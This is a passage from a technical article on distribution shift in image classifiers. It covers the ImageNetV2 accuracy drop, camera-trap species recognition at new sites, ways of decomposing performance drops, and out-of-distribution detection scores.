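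Collecting more votes per image reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Using a simplified model of the procedure, Engstrom and colleagues showed that the distribution of true rates in the matched set is a blend of the intended distribution and that of the unfiltered pool. The intended distribution has weight $n/(n+\alpha+\beta)$, where $n$ is the number of workers per image and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe how the pool's true rates are spread. The team set both to 2 for illustration, which gives the intended distribution a weight of 71% with ten workers and 91% with 40.

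### What the correction leaves unexplained

Engstrom and colleagues then had 40 workers judge every image in ImageNetV2 and a sample of the old images, mixed together in the same grids. The old images averaged 85.2% and the new ones 80.7%, so the new images, which had been slightly ahead, were now almost five points behind. Both figures are well above those from 2019, probably because the team paid more and hired only workers with good records. Since the workers could not tell which images were new, these changes should have affected both sets about equally.

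The bias also appears in the 2019 votes. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five votes per image instead of ten, the accuracy drop grew from 12 points to 14, as expected if noise in the votes were causing it. They also chose images using five votes and compared those votes with the ones they had set aside. On average, the votes used for choosing overstated the acceptance rate by two to three points.

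To measure the effect on accuracy, the team asked how a classifier would do on ImageNetV2 if its images had the same true acceptance rates as the old ones:

$$A_{\text{adjusted}} = \int_0^1 P(\text{correct} \mid s)\, p_{\text{old}}(s)\, ds$$

$P(\text{correct} \mid s)$ is the classifier's accuracy on new images with true rate $s$, and $p_{\text{old}}(s)$ is how common that rate is among the old images. Nobody can observe $s$ directly, so the team estimated the result in three ways.

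1. Using the observed rates from the 40 votes as if they were the true ones reduced the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. This repeats the original mistake in a milder form, so 5.7 is probably too high.
2. A standard statistical technique called the jackknife leaves out one vote at a time, measures how much the answer changes, and uses this to estimate the bias that remains. It brought the drop down to 4.6 points.
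3. Fitting smooth curves to the true rates, with the randomness of voting built into the model, gave 3.6 ± 1.5 points.

The third estimate relies most on assumptions about the shape of the curves, but the team found that making the curves more or less flexible changed the result little. Even the crudest of the three methods halves the original drop.

On the third estimate, about 8 of the 11.7 points come from the difference in acceptance rates. This is still a distribution shift in P(X), the mix of images, because ImageNetV2 contains more pictures whose labels people hesitate to accept. The classifiers got those pictures wrong more often, but those 8 points are not evidence that classifiers do worse on new pictures that are as clear as the old ones. Only the remaining 3.6 points could be evidence of that, and they may have other causes, including overfitting.

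Engstrom and colleagues name two more biases that could explain part of the remaining drop. Some workers accept almost every image and others very few, which adds noise that the correction doesn't account for. Also, two groups of workers had accepted the old images, several years apart and perhaps by slightly different standards, while only the second group had accepted the new ones.

The correction also weakens the earlier argument against overfitting. In this team's analysis, it lowers the slope of the line from 1.13 ± 0.05 to 1.01 ± 0.09, so it is no longer clear that better classifiers lose less accuracy. The usual account of overfitting predicts that they lose more, but they don't appear to do that either.

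People seem to cope with the new images better than classifiers do. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) cites an experiment in which people were about equally accurate on both sets, which suggests that part of the extra difficulty is specific to classifiers. This result is compatible with the lower acceptance rates, because naming an object and deciding whether a suggested name fits are different tasks.

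### Did the new images have more than one right answer?

In work revised in 2025, Anzaku and colleagues argue that much of the drop comes from how answers are scored. They tested 315 classifiers and found that ordinary top-1 accuracy fell by 6 to 14 points. When they accepted any valid label, the drop was 0 to 11 points, and 78 classifiers lost less than one point. They attribute this to images with several valid labels, which make up about 48% of ImageNetV2 but 16% of the old set. On these images, a classifier can be marked wrong for naming an object that is present but isn't the labelled one.

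However, the two percentages come from different annotation projects. The 16% for the old images is based on labels that Beyer's team collected in 2020, and the 48% for ImageNetV2 is based on labels from *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024). Anzaku and colleagues mention an earlier study that labelled 1,000 images from each set and found several valid labels on 30.0% of the old images and 34.4% of the new ones. The ReImageNet figure for the old images, 33.3%, is also about twice the 16% from Beyer's labels. Most of the difference between the two percentages is therefore probably due to how thoroughly each team labelled.

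Generous labelling makes a test easier. If annotators list three objects in a new picture but would have listed only one in a similar old picture, the classifier has three possible correct answers on the new picture and one on the old. The accuracy drop would then shrink even if the old scoring had been fair. To settle the question, the same people would have to label both sets under the same rules.

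Anzaku and colleagues also used a stricter measure, which scores a classifier's top $k$ answers for an image with $k$ valid labels and gives equal weight to each group of images with the same number of labels. On this measure the drop was 0 to 6 points, but this result is hard to interpret because the calculation must have differed from the formula in the paper. The formula gives credit for each of the 1,000 categories that a classifier correctly leaves out, so even nine wrong answers for a picture of nine objects would score 98.2%. Yet the paper reports scores of only 67% to 75% for the best classifiers on artificial pictures containing two to nine objects.

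The paper's results also don't fully support its conclusion that classifiers do equally well or better on ImageNetV2 on average. On the stricter measure, classifiers still did better on the old set in most comparisons between images with the same number of labels.

### How many of the new labels are wrong?

The labels in ImageNetV2 may contain mistakes too. In 2026 Volkov and colleagues estimated how many labels are wrong in six test sets derived from ImageNet, without relabelling any of them. They counted how often the label was contradicted when GPT-5.4 and the largest SigLIP 2 model gave the same answer. They did the same on ImageNet, using their own new labels and only the categories in each derived set.

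ImageNetV2 is the only one of the six datasets designed to replicate the original ImageNet. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that an earlier classifier got wrong, and ObjectNet shows household objects in unusual positions and places. ImageNet-R contains artworks, toys and other renditions, ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings, and CounterAnimal shows animals against unusual backgrounds.

| Test set | Images where the models agree | Shared answer contradicts the label | Same figure for ImageNet | Estimated minimum of wrong labels |
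|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 6,801 | 11.15% | 4.74% | 436 |
| ImageNet-A | 3,541 | 14.80% | 2.57% | 433 |
| ObjectNet | 11,916 | 8.96% | 5.30% | 436 |
| ImageNet-R | 22,622 | 4.99% | 2.97% | 456 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 33,120 | 13.38% | 4.74% | 2,861 |
| CounterAnimal | 10,444 | 4.76% | 1.95% | 293 |

The last column comes from a subtraction. On ImageNet, the two models agree on an answer that the new labels reject 4.74% of the time, which Volkov and colleagues take as the rate at which both make the same mistake. Anything above that rate on another test set they attribute to wrong labels. For ImageNetV2 this gives

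$$(0.1115 - 0.0474) \times 6{,}801 \approx 436$$

Volkov and colleagues call this a lower bound, and it does omit some wrong labels, such as those on images where the models disagree. But the bound depends on their stated assumption that the models share mistakes no more often on the new images than on the old ones. A real distribution shift could easily violate that assumption, for example if an odd camera angle leads both models to label a stool as a drum. If the rate of shared mistakes on ImageNetV2 were 8% instead of 4.74%, the same subtraction would give about 214 wrong labels, and at 11.15% it would give none.

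Volkov and colleagues chose these two models because they took earlier work by Kisel and colleagues to show that the models' error patterns are "uncorrelated". Kisel and colleagues found only that multimodal models resemble other vision models less than those models resemble one another. They also tested GPT-4o, which is older than GPT-5.4, and used only images from ImageNet, so their work cannot show whether the models' mistakes coincide more often on unfamiliar kinds of picture. The assumption that errors are uncorrelated is least plausible for ImageNet-A, because pictures that one classifier misclassified are more likely than most to be misclassified by two others.

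The two percentages also use different scoring rules. On ImageNet, the shared answer could match any of the valid labels in ReImageNet, while on ImageNetV2 it had to match the single recorded label. Some of the 436 labels may therefore be correct but incomplete.

For the same reason, the estimate cannot show that label errors caused the accuracy drop. The drop is measured against accuracy on the original ImageNet, where about 12% of labels are incorrect by Volkov and colleagues' own count. Label errors would add to the drop only if ImageNetV2 had a higher error rate than that, and the estimated 436 in 10,000 is about 4%. The true rate could be higher, but the calculation does not show that it is above 12%. There is more direct evidence for ObjectNet. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* cites an earlier analysis that found possible problems with ObjectNet's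 labels, but still found a substantial drop after allowing for them.

A small team could check the estimate for ImageNetV2. The two models contradict the label on about 758 of the 6,801 images, few enough for the team to judge blind. If the team rejected fewer than 436 of those labels, that would mean the models share mistakes more often on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet, and the supposed lower bound would be too high.

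## Camera traps at new sites: a measured distribution shift

Microsoft's image-tagging service once tagged photographs of empty green hillsides "sheep". In Nautilus' *This Neural Net Hallucinates Sheep* (2018), the optics researcher Janelle Shane reports that she zoomed in on one of the pictures and found no sheep, and that the same thing happened with every landscape of this type. Real sheep in odd places were misidentified. In tests that mostly used a different program, sheep indoors were labelled cats, and sheep or goats in somebody's arms were labelled dogs.

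*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) gives a similar example with cows. A commercial tagging service gave "cow" a score of 99% for a cow in an Alpine pasture. For a cow on a beach, the service's top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore".

The programs had probably learned a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training images but is not part of what the label means. People mostly photograph sheep in fields, so a network can lower its training penalty by responding to grass as well as to sheep. Testing it on more photographs of sheep in fields would not reveal the problem. Still, we can't tell from a few chosen pictures how common the problem is, and a sheep in a kitchen differs from a sheep on a hill in lighting, pose and distance as well as background.

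### The same animals in front of new cameras

Camera traps allow a more careful comparison. Biologists fix these cameras in place outdoors, where heat or movement triggers a short burst of pictures. The background hardly changes between pictures, and no photographer centres the animal or waits for good light.

Beery and colleagues used 57,868 images from 20 camera traps in the American Southwest, keeping to one region so that the same species would appear throughout. They picked nine cameras at random for testing and one more for tuning. For the other ten, they trained a classifier on pictures from even days and tested it on pictures from odd days. They alternated days because splitting at a single date would have mixed in seasonal changes in the plants and animals.

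The classifier, which had 15 animal categories, was wrong on 19% of whole pictures from familiar cameras and 41% of those from new cameras. The overall mix of species was similar in the two test sets, so the higher error rate probably wasn't just due to the new cameras photographing more of the difficult animals. A shortage of training pictures doesn't explain much of the gap either. When the experiment used pictures cropped to the area around the animal, going from a quarter of the training images to all of them raised accuracy at new cameras from 80.6% to 83.4%.

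The ability to find animals carried over to new cameras much better than the ability to identify them. A separate detector that could use a whole burst of pictures scored about 85 out of 100 at both familiar and new cameras.

If the team had split the pictures at random, every camera would have contributed to both training and testing, and the loss would have stayed hidden. Many published scores still come from such splits. In *Democratising Camera Trap AI*, Fergus, Stephens and colleagues (2026) report a score of 0.984 out of 1 for a detector of British mammals, but note that the test images came from the same pool of sites as the training images. They also cite two earlier tests at new sites. A model trained in the United States correctly classified 81.8% of Canadian images of the same species, and a team in Gabon reached 90% at 227 camera stations kept out of training.

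A split by site measures how much accuracy falls at new sites, but it doesn't show which differences between the sites cause the drop. Beery and colleagues' cameras differed in background, angle and lighting, and some used infrared light at night while others used a white flash. Each camera also had its own mix of animals, even though the totals were similar.

### Changing only the background

To reduce the influence of the background, Beery and colleagues repeated the experiment with pictures cropped to a box around each animal.

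| Error rate | Familiar cameras | New cameras | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pictures | 19.1% | 41.0% | 22.0 points |
| Cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% | 11.4 points |

Cropping halved the difference in error rate between new and familiar cameras, which suggests that the background caused about half of it, but the experiment doesn't settle the amount. Errors at familiar cameras also fell by more than half, perhaps because the animal now filled more of the picture. The error rate at new cameras was 2.2 times the rate at familiar ones for whole pictures and 2.4 times for cropped ones, so the relative disadvantage of new cameras grew. A cropped picture also keeps a little of the background and all the effects of the lighting and the camera.

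A stricter test is to cut an animal out of one picture and paste it into another with a different background. If the label changes, the background caused the change, at least for that picture. The cut edges might also confuse the classifier, so the tester should also paste the animal onto a second background of the original kind and check that the label stays the same. Another option is to erase the animal. If the classifier still outputs "sheep" after the sheep is erased, something else in the picture is producing the label, as on Shane's hillsides.

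Such edits can establish a cause of an individual picture's classification. To estimate how much of a drop in accuracy the background explains, researchers would need a large, representative set of edited pictures.

### New regions and vaguer answers

On another continent, the animals change along with the background. In *WildIng*, Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo (2026) used camera-trap images from the Serengeti in Tanzania to train a program that matches pictures to category names. It reached 84.8% accuracy on African images but 16.2% on Beery and colleagues' American ones. This fall of 69 points is three times the loss in the 2018 comparison, but it includes the effect of species missing from the training images, so it doesn't measure the effect of new backgrounds alone.

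Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, had already attributed failures in new regions to both causes. They proposed combining a general detector, which finds animals in any region, with a classifier trained on a small set of local pictures.

Google's *SpeciesNet* also separates finding from naming, but its classifier is meant for use worldwide. A detector called MegaDetector locates the animal, and the classifier then scores more than 2,000 labels, including species and broader groups such as the cat family. If no species scores high enough, the program moves up to genus, family and beyond until it reaches a group that does. For example, if red deer, fallow deer and roe deer score 40%, 35% and 15%, the program can choose "deer family" based on their combined score of 90%. The program also moves up if the user has named a country and the best-scoring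 species is not on that country's list. Google warns that if the user doesn't name a country, the program may label an animal in England a kangaroo.

*Where wild things roam* (Birch and Morris, 2026) reports that on test images from projects kept out of training, SpeciesNet named a species 83% of the time and was right in 94.5% of those cases. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (Fergus, 2026) reports that on images from Kenya, Namibia and Malawi, SpeciesNet named a species in only 57% of images but was right in 93.6% of those cases. In another 31.7% of images it gave a correct but broader label, such as "mammal", and in 7.8% it gave a broader label that was wrong, such as "deer family" for an African antelope.

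The move to these sites seems to have made SpeciesNet's answers less specific without making its species names much less reliable. However, the two tests involved different animals, and some of the African sites may not have been new to SpeciesNet, because its training data include public collections.

Fergus put SpeciesNet's accuracy at 53%, not counting correct but broad labels such as "mammal" because they don't help a ranger who wants an alert about buffalo. Counting them would raise the figure to about 85%. Most of SpeciesNet's difficulty with these images therefore produced labels that were too broad, which a search for surprising labels would miss.

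Programs that can't fall back in this way are more likely to produce a surprising label. The examples in *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026), a study of British wildlife, include difficult pictures such as blurred or partial views.

For these examples, *Standing on Open Shoulders* reports that SpeciesNet usually returned "bird", "mammal" or "deer family". The European classifier DeepFaune twice predicted an animal that does not live in Britain, once a raccoon and once a chamois (a mountain goat-antelope). The examples were hand-picked, so they illustrate the difference but do not measure it.

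### Retraining on local images

If unfamiliar surroundings cause the errors, training on pictures from the new site should reduce them. Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, tried this at 546 camera traps, following each one for at least six months. They started with BioCLIP 2, a model trained on pictures of living things, and gave it a list of the species expected at each site. Without local training, its accuracy was above 90% at 161 sites but only 50% to 80% at 162 others. (Accuracy here is the average over species, so a rare animal counts as much as a common one.)

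The team divided each camera's pictures into periods of about a month. It trained the model on all the labelled pictures up to a given period and tested it on the next one, as a biologist updating a model in the field would have to do. The results for 20 selected cameras follow.

| Training on local pictures | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 75.8% |
| Ordinary retraining on past pictures | 53.2% |
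| Improved retraining on past pictures | 82.2% |
| Improved retraining on pictures from all periods | 90.4% |

Ordinary retraining did more harm than good, largely because a camera trap photographs whatever walks past. On average, the two most common species at a site made up about 71% of its pictures, and a network that sees mostly deer learns to answer "deer". The improved method changes the softmax formula used in training to

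$$p_y = \frac{n_y e^{z_y}}{\sum_c n_c e^{z_c}}$$

where $z_c$ is the logit of species $c$ and $n_c$ is its number of training pictures. With 90 pictures of deer, 10 of foxes and equal logits, the formula already gives deer 90%, so the network has no need to raise the deer logit just because deer are common. When the model classifies new pictures, the team leaves out the counts. The method also keeps the model's original numbers fixed and trains only a small set of added ones, which helps to preserve what the model already knew. In a separate test on 20 cameras, neither change helped noticeably alone, but together they raised accuracy from 85.9% to 90.3%.

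The last row of the table is an upper limit, because a model can't be trained on pictures that haven't been taken yet. Jeon and colleagues attribute most of the gap between 82.2% and 90.4% to changes over time, such as plants growing, seasons changing and animals moving in or out. But training on all periods also means training on more pictures, which may explain some of the gap.

Even with pictures from all periods, the improved method did worse than no local training at 72 of the 546 sites. The shortfall was 5 points or less at 48 of these. The team examined 22 sites with larger shortfalls (its counts leave two of the 72 unexplained). It blamed poor image quality at 16 of them, because blurred and badly exposed pictures can mislead a model during training. At the other six, where accuracy fell by more than 10 points, it found a severe mismatch between the training and test pictures. One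 set might be mostly daytime pictures, for example, and the other mostly night-time ones.

An improvement after local retraining doesn't show what the model learned from the local pictures. In a further test at ten sites, Jeon and colleagues made the model choose from 1,096 categories, and local training raised its accuracy from 37.8% to 76.7%. When the model had the list of local species, the same training raised accuracy only from 82.5% to 83.7%. At those sites, the model seems to have learned mainly which animals to expect, and very little about unfamiliar backgrounds.

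Accuracy at new sites also depends on the program's design. Fergus compared three programs trained on the same collection of African images. One used MegaDetector to find the animals and a separate classifier to name them, and it reached 90.1% accuracy at sites in countries that had supplied none of its training images. The other two did both jobs in a single step and reached only about 55%, mostly because they failed to find an animal in about a quarter of the pictures. So if retraining doesn't help, the program's design may be the reason, and the errors could still be due to a distribution shift.

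### Testing for a changed population

Retraining needs labels, which take time to collect. A two-sample test, which checks whether two batches of images could plausibly have come from the same population, needs only the images. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (Lyu, Turcan and Wilder, 2026) mentions such tests, along with classifiers, as ways to identify a change in P(X), the mix of inputs. To use a classifier, one trains it to tell old images from new ones and then tries it on images left out of training. If the batches are equally large and the classifier is right clearly more than half the time, the populations differ.

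For two camera traps, the answer will almost always be yes, since a single tree in the frame can identify the camera. The result is informative only if the tester first decides which differences matter, for example by comparing images cropped to the animals. The test must also account for the similarity between pictures from the same camera, because a thousand pictures of one clearing are much weaker evidence about a region than a thousand from different places. For this reason, Fergus calculated margins of error by resampling whole camera sites when the data identified them.

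A detectable change may also be harmless. Jeon and colleagues tested whether a biologist could use signals from unlabelled pictures to decide when to update a model. Updating would have helped in half of the test cases. One signal was the model's confidence, and the other was the distance between the features a network extracted from new pictures and those it extracted from earlier ones. Each signal led to the right decision 47% to 48% of the time, about the same as chance.

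None of these methods uses labels for the new images, so none can detect concept shift on its own.

### Dividing up a drop in performance

With a sample of labelled images from the new population, it is possible to go further. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, divide a drop in performance into three parts that call for different remedies. They start from the fact that old and new labels can only be compared for kinds of image that occur in both populations. They therefore define a shared population, in which a kind of image is common only if it is reasonably common in both:

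$$s(x) \propto \frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}$$

Here $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ are how common images of kind $x$ are in the old and new populations. Let $R_P(x)$ be the classifier's error rate on such images under the old labelling rule, meaning the old relation between images and correct labels, and $R_Q(x)$ its error rate under the new rule. The rise in error is then

$$E_Q[R_Q] - E_P[R_P] = \big(E_S[R_P] - E_P[R_P]\big) + E_S[R_Q - R_P] + \big(E_Q[R_Q] - E_S[R_Q]\big)$$

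where $E_P$, $E_Q$ and $E_S$ are averages over the old, new and shared populations.

A hypothetical classifier has an error rate of 10% at its old cameras and 30% at a new one in the mountains, where the staff also use different names for some animals.

| Kind of picture | Share at old cameras | Error there | Share at new camera | Error there | Share in shared population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
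| Daytime, no snow | 66.7% | 2% | 25% | 7% | 50% |
| Night, no snow | 33.3% | 26% | 40% | 33% | 50% |
| Snow | 0% | none to test | 35% | 43% | 0% |
| All pictures | 100% | 10% | 100% | 30% | 100% |

On the shared population, the error rate is the average of 2% and 26%, or 14%, under the old labelling rule. Under the new rule it is the average of 7% and 33%, or 20%. The rise of 20 points divides as follows:

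- **4 points (from 10% to 14%)** arise because night pictures, which were already difficult, are more common in the shared population than at the old cameras. Retraining with more weight on the old night pictures may help.
- **6 points (from 14% to 20%)** arise because the same kinds of picture now have different correct labels. The remedy is to collect labels that follow the new rule, or to give the classifier information that accounts for the difference.
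- **10 points (from 20% to 30%)** arise because the new camera takes many pictures of kinds that are rare or absent in the shared population, here mainly snow. The classifier needs labelled pictures of snow.

Real pictures don't come sorted into three kinds, so Cai and colleagues train a second classifier to estimate whether an image came from the old or the new population. With samples of equal size, they weight each old image by its estimated probability of being new, and each new image by its estimated probability of being old. In the example, an old daytime picture gets a weight of 0.27, an old night picture 0.55, and a new snow picture 0. The weighted error rates in the two samples then estimate the 14% and the 20%.

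The middle part is the hardest to interpret. Cai and colleagues trained a model on West Virginia census data to predict whether people had jobs, leaving out their education. The model did worse in Maryland, and the method attributed much of the drop to a changed relation between people's details and their employment. But the definition of having a job was the same in both states. People in Maryland tend to have more education, which the model had no information about. The middle part can thus include the effect of anything missing from the inputs, and Lyu and colleagues describe it as an unexplained residual. With images, a missing feature could just as easily be mistaken for a change in the labelling rule.

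### Is "distribution shift" an explanation?

A sceptic could object that any two collections of pictures differ in some way, so anyone can blame any failure on a distribution shift without explaining it. People will look for a difference in the trees, the light or the animals only if a classifier does badly at a new site, and they will find one.

The objection is fair when the only evidence is that accuracy fell and the pictures look different, as in Jeon and colleagues' account of the 22 sites. They looked at the failures and named plausible causes, but left filtering out the poor pictures to future work. They could test their explanation for the other six sites by using the same mix of day and night pictures for training and testing. If the shortfall remained, the mismatch would not have been its cause.

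An explanation that names a particular change predicts that undoing the change will reduce the errors. Cai and colleagues made this kind of check in three experiments with census data:

- When they added education to the West Virginia model, its accuracy in Maryland rose from 61% to 70%.
- A model trained only on people aged 25 or younger was right for 66% of the general population. A model trained on more people of all ages reached 73%.
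- Where young people were merely too common in the training data, giving them less weight raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

The researchers had created these shifts themselves, so they knew what to undo. People using camera traps in a forest rarely know this. Education also helps to predict employment in West Virginia, so part of the first gain may have come from a better model rather than from correcting the shift. Testing the new model on the old population as well can separate the two effects. If accuracy rises just as much there, the change has improved the model in general without closing the gap.

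The prediction can also fail, as it did in Cai and colleagues' study of satellite images. They trained classifiers on images from before 2013 and tested them on images from 2016 or later. For an ordinary classifier, they used the method to attribute most of the drop in accuracy to a change in the mix of images, as described by the network's features. They then examined a classifier trained to make its features for old and new images hard to tell apart. This reduced the part of the drop attributed to the changed mix, but accuracy on the new images did not improve. The relation between features and labels now differed more between the two periods. Either the changed mix was not the real cause, or the training had also removed information needed to tell the categories apart.

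## A dog shown to a classifier that knows only airplanes, cats and trucks

When no species scores high enough, SpeciesNet can use the broader label "mammal". Most classifiers have no such label, so engineers often add an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, which gives each image a familiarity score and flags the image if the score is below a threshold. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested this approach by showing dogs to a network they had trained to recognise only airplanes, cats and trucks. The network classified about 95% of new pictures in those three categories correctly.

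A score measuring how far a picture's features lay from those of the training pictures had an AUROC of 0.537. This means that, given a random dog picture and a random picture from the three familiar categories, the score has a 53.7% chance of ranking the dog as less familiar, compared with 50% for random guessing.

### Why the dogs looked like cats

When Li and colleagues plotted the features, those of the dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of the cats. The penalty used in training depends only on the probabilities of "airplane", "cat" and "truck", so it falls when the network finds features that distinguish a cat from a vehicle. Fur and ears would be enough, and dogs have both. A feature that separates dogs from cats, such as the length of the muzzle, doesn't lower the penalty unless it also helps classify airplanes and trucks, though the network may still pick up such features by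 chance.

The missing distinction need not be hard to learn. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) describes a similar case in a much larger network trained on ImageNet's 1,000 categories, which include the sea lion but not the fur seal. With a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, the paper's best detector also accepted as familiar 98% of pictures of Galápagos fur seals, which the network often labelled "sea lion". A similar network with a longer label set that included "fur seal" labelled 92% of them correctly.

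### Four familiarity scores

Most detectors use either the logits $z_k$ or the features $h$ from the layer just before them. In all four of these common scores, a higher value means a more familiar image.

- **Maximum softmax probability**, $\max_k p_k$, is the probability of the top label.
- **Maximum logit**, $\max_k z_k$, is the highest score before softmax.
- **The energy score**, $\log \sum_k e^{z_k}$, combines all the logits, though the highest ones count most. (Some papers, including the one by Jaziri and colleagues, put a minus sign in front, so that a high value means an unfamiliar image.)
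- **The Mahalanobis score**, $-\min_c\,(h-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_c)$, measures the distance to the nearest category. Here $\mu_c$ is the average of the features of the training images in category $c$, and $\Sigma$ describes how widely features spread around these averages. With a single feature, an image 4 units from the nearest average scores -4 if the standard deviation is 2, but -16 if it is 1.

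Li and colleagues used the Mahalanobis score in the dog test. The other three scores all come from the logits but can give conflicting results, as they do for the two sets of logits in the softmax example.

| | First image | Second image |
|---|---|---|
| Logits for cat, dog and truck | 1.0, 0.5, 4.0 | -7.0, -7.5, -4.0 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Maximum logit | 4.0 | -4.0 |
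| Energy score | 4.08 | -3.92 |

The logarithm of the top probability always equals the maximum logit minus the energy score. That difference is -0.08 for both images, so softmax discards the overall level of the logits.

The discarded level of the logits can be useful, because unfamiliar images tend to produce lower logits (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023, *ImageNet-OOD*). But this tendency is much stronger in some networks than in others. Guglielmo and Masana tested the energy score on five networks trained on ImageNet (2026, *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*). The AUROC was 0.84 for a ResNet-50, a design from 2015, and 0.59 for the larger of two ConvNeXt networks, a newer design that classifies ImageNet more accurately.

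### Uncertain labels and unfamiliar images

Li and colleagues argue that better formulas won't solve the problem, because the scores measure the wrong thing. Scores based on logits measure how uncertain the network is about which label to give, and scores based on features measure how unusual the features are, but neither measures the chance that an image came from a different population.

A familiar image can have an uncertain label, as when an ImageNet photograph shows objects from several categories. Li and colleagues used labels collected by Beyer's team to find such photographs, then compared them with pictures of objects outside all ImageNet categories. Scores based on logits separated the two groups with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

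Li and colleagues trained a small network to tell cars from trucks. It labelled clear pictures of dogs "truck" with about the same confidence as real trucks, so no confidence threshold could have rejected the dogs without also rejecting the trucks.

By Bayes' rule, the odds that an image $x$ belongs to a new population are

$$\frac{P(\text{new}\mid x)}{P(\text{familiar}\mid x)} = \frac{p(x\mid \text{new})}{p(x\mid \text{familiar})}\times\frac{P(\text{new})}{P(\text{familiar})}$$

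Training images contain information about only one of these quantities, $p(x\mid \text{familiar})$, and even a perfect model of it would not be enough. In an example from Li and colleagues, each image is a single number. Familiar images follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar images follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1.

A perfect model of the familiar images rates numbers as less familiar the further they are from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of 0.855. Rating higher numbers as less familiar gives 0.921. But if the unfamiliar images were centred on -2 instead of 2, this simpler rule would score 0.079, and the perfect model would still score 0.855. The best rule therefore depends on where the unfamiliar images are, which nobody knows in advance.

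The dog test is arguably unfair, because whether a dog is unfamiliar depends on what the categories mean. Yang and colleagues ask whether a cat is new to a classifier trained on dogs and vehicles, since the classifier might equally well separate animals from vehicles. Similarly, the "cat" category here could mean furry animals, and a dog would then be an unusual example of a familiar category, which is a covariate shift rather than a semantic one. The label "cat" would be good enough for sorting pets from vehicles, but not for operating a door that should admit only cats. The training pictures alone don't determine whether the label should mean cats or furry animals.

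### How much better could a detector do?

To find out how much information the features contain, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a simple classifier, on features from images labeled as familiar or unfamiliar, then tested whether it could separate new images of both kinds. Ordinary detectors are not trained on such labeled examples. Even with this advantage, the oracle could not fully separate ImageNet's categories from the new objects in ImageNet-OOD, the test set that Yang and colleagues built. With features from the largest network, which was trained on a vast collection of internet images, its AUROC was still more than 5 points short of perfect.

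Li and colleagues call this shortfall irreducible, which is a little too strong. Their oracle could only use a straight boundary through the features, and a more flexible oracle might have done better. Information missing from the last layer may also survive in earlier ones. But real detectors did much worse than the oracle, so they left a lot of available information unused.

Much of the gap came from irrelevant features. The Mahalanobis score uses every direction in which the features vary, although only a few may separate familiar images from a given kind of unfamiliar one. When Li and colleagues kept only the most useful directions, the AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. But they had to look at the unfamiliar images to choose those directions, and the ones that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made the score worse at detecting unfamiliar textures, plants and animals.

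Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found a similar gap in 19 tests on seven datasets, some of which consisted of documents or text. The signals came from changes in a network's features when parts of the network were switched off. A simple classifier trained on labelled examples, both familiar and unfamiliar, reached an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00. No detector trained only on familiar examples matched it, although the gap was sometimes small.

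### Training on stand-in outliers

If detectors need to see unfamiliar images, one remedy is to supply some during training. In outlier exposure, engineers add a second collection of pictures from outside the label set and train the network to spread its probability evenly over all the labels for them. The penalty becomes

$$L = L_{\text{familiar}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{outliers}}$$

where $L_{\text{familiar}}$ is the usual cross-entropy, and $L_{\text{outliers}}$ is smallest when every label gets the same probability. The number $\alpha$ sets how much the outliers count. With three categories, the target for a dog would be one third for each label. As *AP-OOD* (2026) explains, engineers rarely have training examples that fully represent the unfamiliar inputs they will meet later, so they use a large and varied collection as a stand-in.

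Li and colleagues compared two networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories. Only one of the networks was trained with outlier exposure. It was better at detecting most kinds of new category, but not handwritten digits, probably because the digits look so unlike the photographs used as outliers.

The researchers also tested both networks on pictures of familiar categories that came from other collections or that they had blurred, darkened or otherwise distorted. Outlier exposure reduced accuracy on these by more than 10%. Training the network to have low confidence on many unusual images seems to have also lowered its confidence on unusual images of familiar categories, such as trucks in fog. This could be a problem for camera traps at new sites.

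Another option is to add the label "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The network then put bottles and cans into that category, but it was poor at doing the same with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups or skyscrapers. Using wolves and foxes as examples of "anything else" might well have helped the classifier that knows only airplanes, cats and trucks to handle dogs, but someone would have had to think of including them before training.

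### Familiar objects in unfamiliar test sets

Test results can also be misleading when the supposedly unfamiliar pictures contain familiar objects. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked 400 random images from each of the test sets that researchers commonly use with ImageNet. Leaving out unclear pictures, they found that 59.5% of the images from Places and 57.0% of those from Species, a collection of wildlife photographs, showed an object from an ImageNet category. Some overlaps were obvious from the names, such as pictures of hayfields, since "hay" is an ImageNet category. Others came from objects in the background.

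Test images meant to be unfamiliar penalise better classifiers when they also contain familiar objects. One showed a flying fox, a large bat that has no ImageNet category, with oranges behind it. A strong network gave the correct label "orange" with high confidence, which the test counted as a failure to notice an unfamiliar image. A weaker network answered "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, which the test counted as a success.

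After these pictures were removed, the share of Species images that detectors wrongly accepted fell by 25.6 percentage points for maximum softmax probability and 33.2 points for the Mahalanobis score, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images. Bitterwolf and colleagues then built a cleaner test set, NINCO, by checking each of its 5,879 images themselves.

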